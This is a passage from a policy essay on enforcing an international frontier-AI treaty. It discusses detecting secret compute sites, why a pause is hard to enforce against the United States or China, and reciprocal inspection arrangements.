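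Secret sites are the bigger problem because a pause cannot stop runs there. *How to Catch a GPU* relies on one analysis for its claim that observers could detect a site with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s, and it does not establish the smallest site they could detect. If inspectors suspect a secret site, they need the government to let them in. A refusal would be a narrow violation that the panel could easily prove, but the run would continue.

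### An accused great power

The procedure is least likely to work against the United States or China. A judge could order a pause, but nobody could enforce it. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that the United States voted against the members of a UN panel that can only write reports. The US delegate, Lovelace, said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty. A treaty that relied on forcing a great power to obey might therefore lose the member it most needed.

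Reciprocity offers a better chance. Wan and colleagues argue that American–Soviet treaties had strong verification because both sides were equally motivated and able to demand it. The United States and China might accept the same stage-one rules if each could send inspectors to the other's sites alongside a neutral chair, much as the Hague rules put both sides' appointees on a commission. Neither could veto a particular inspection, but each would know that the other was subject to the same scrutiny. The rules would also have to bind Brazil and every other member, or the two powers would again have protections that the rest lacked.

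If the accused power still refused, the panel could proceed to stage two using satellite images, chip export records and whatever the power had declared. The panel might find only that the power had broken its duty to cooperate. Rivals would then know that the power had defied an order it had agreed in advance to obey, but they would have to choose a response without knowing what its chips had computed.
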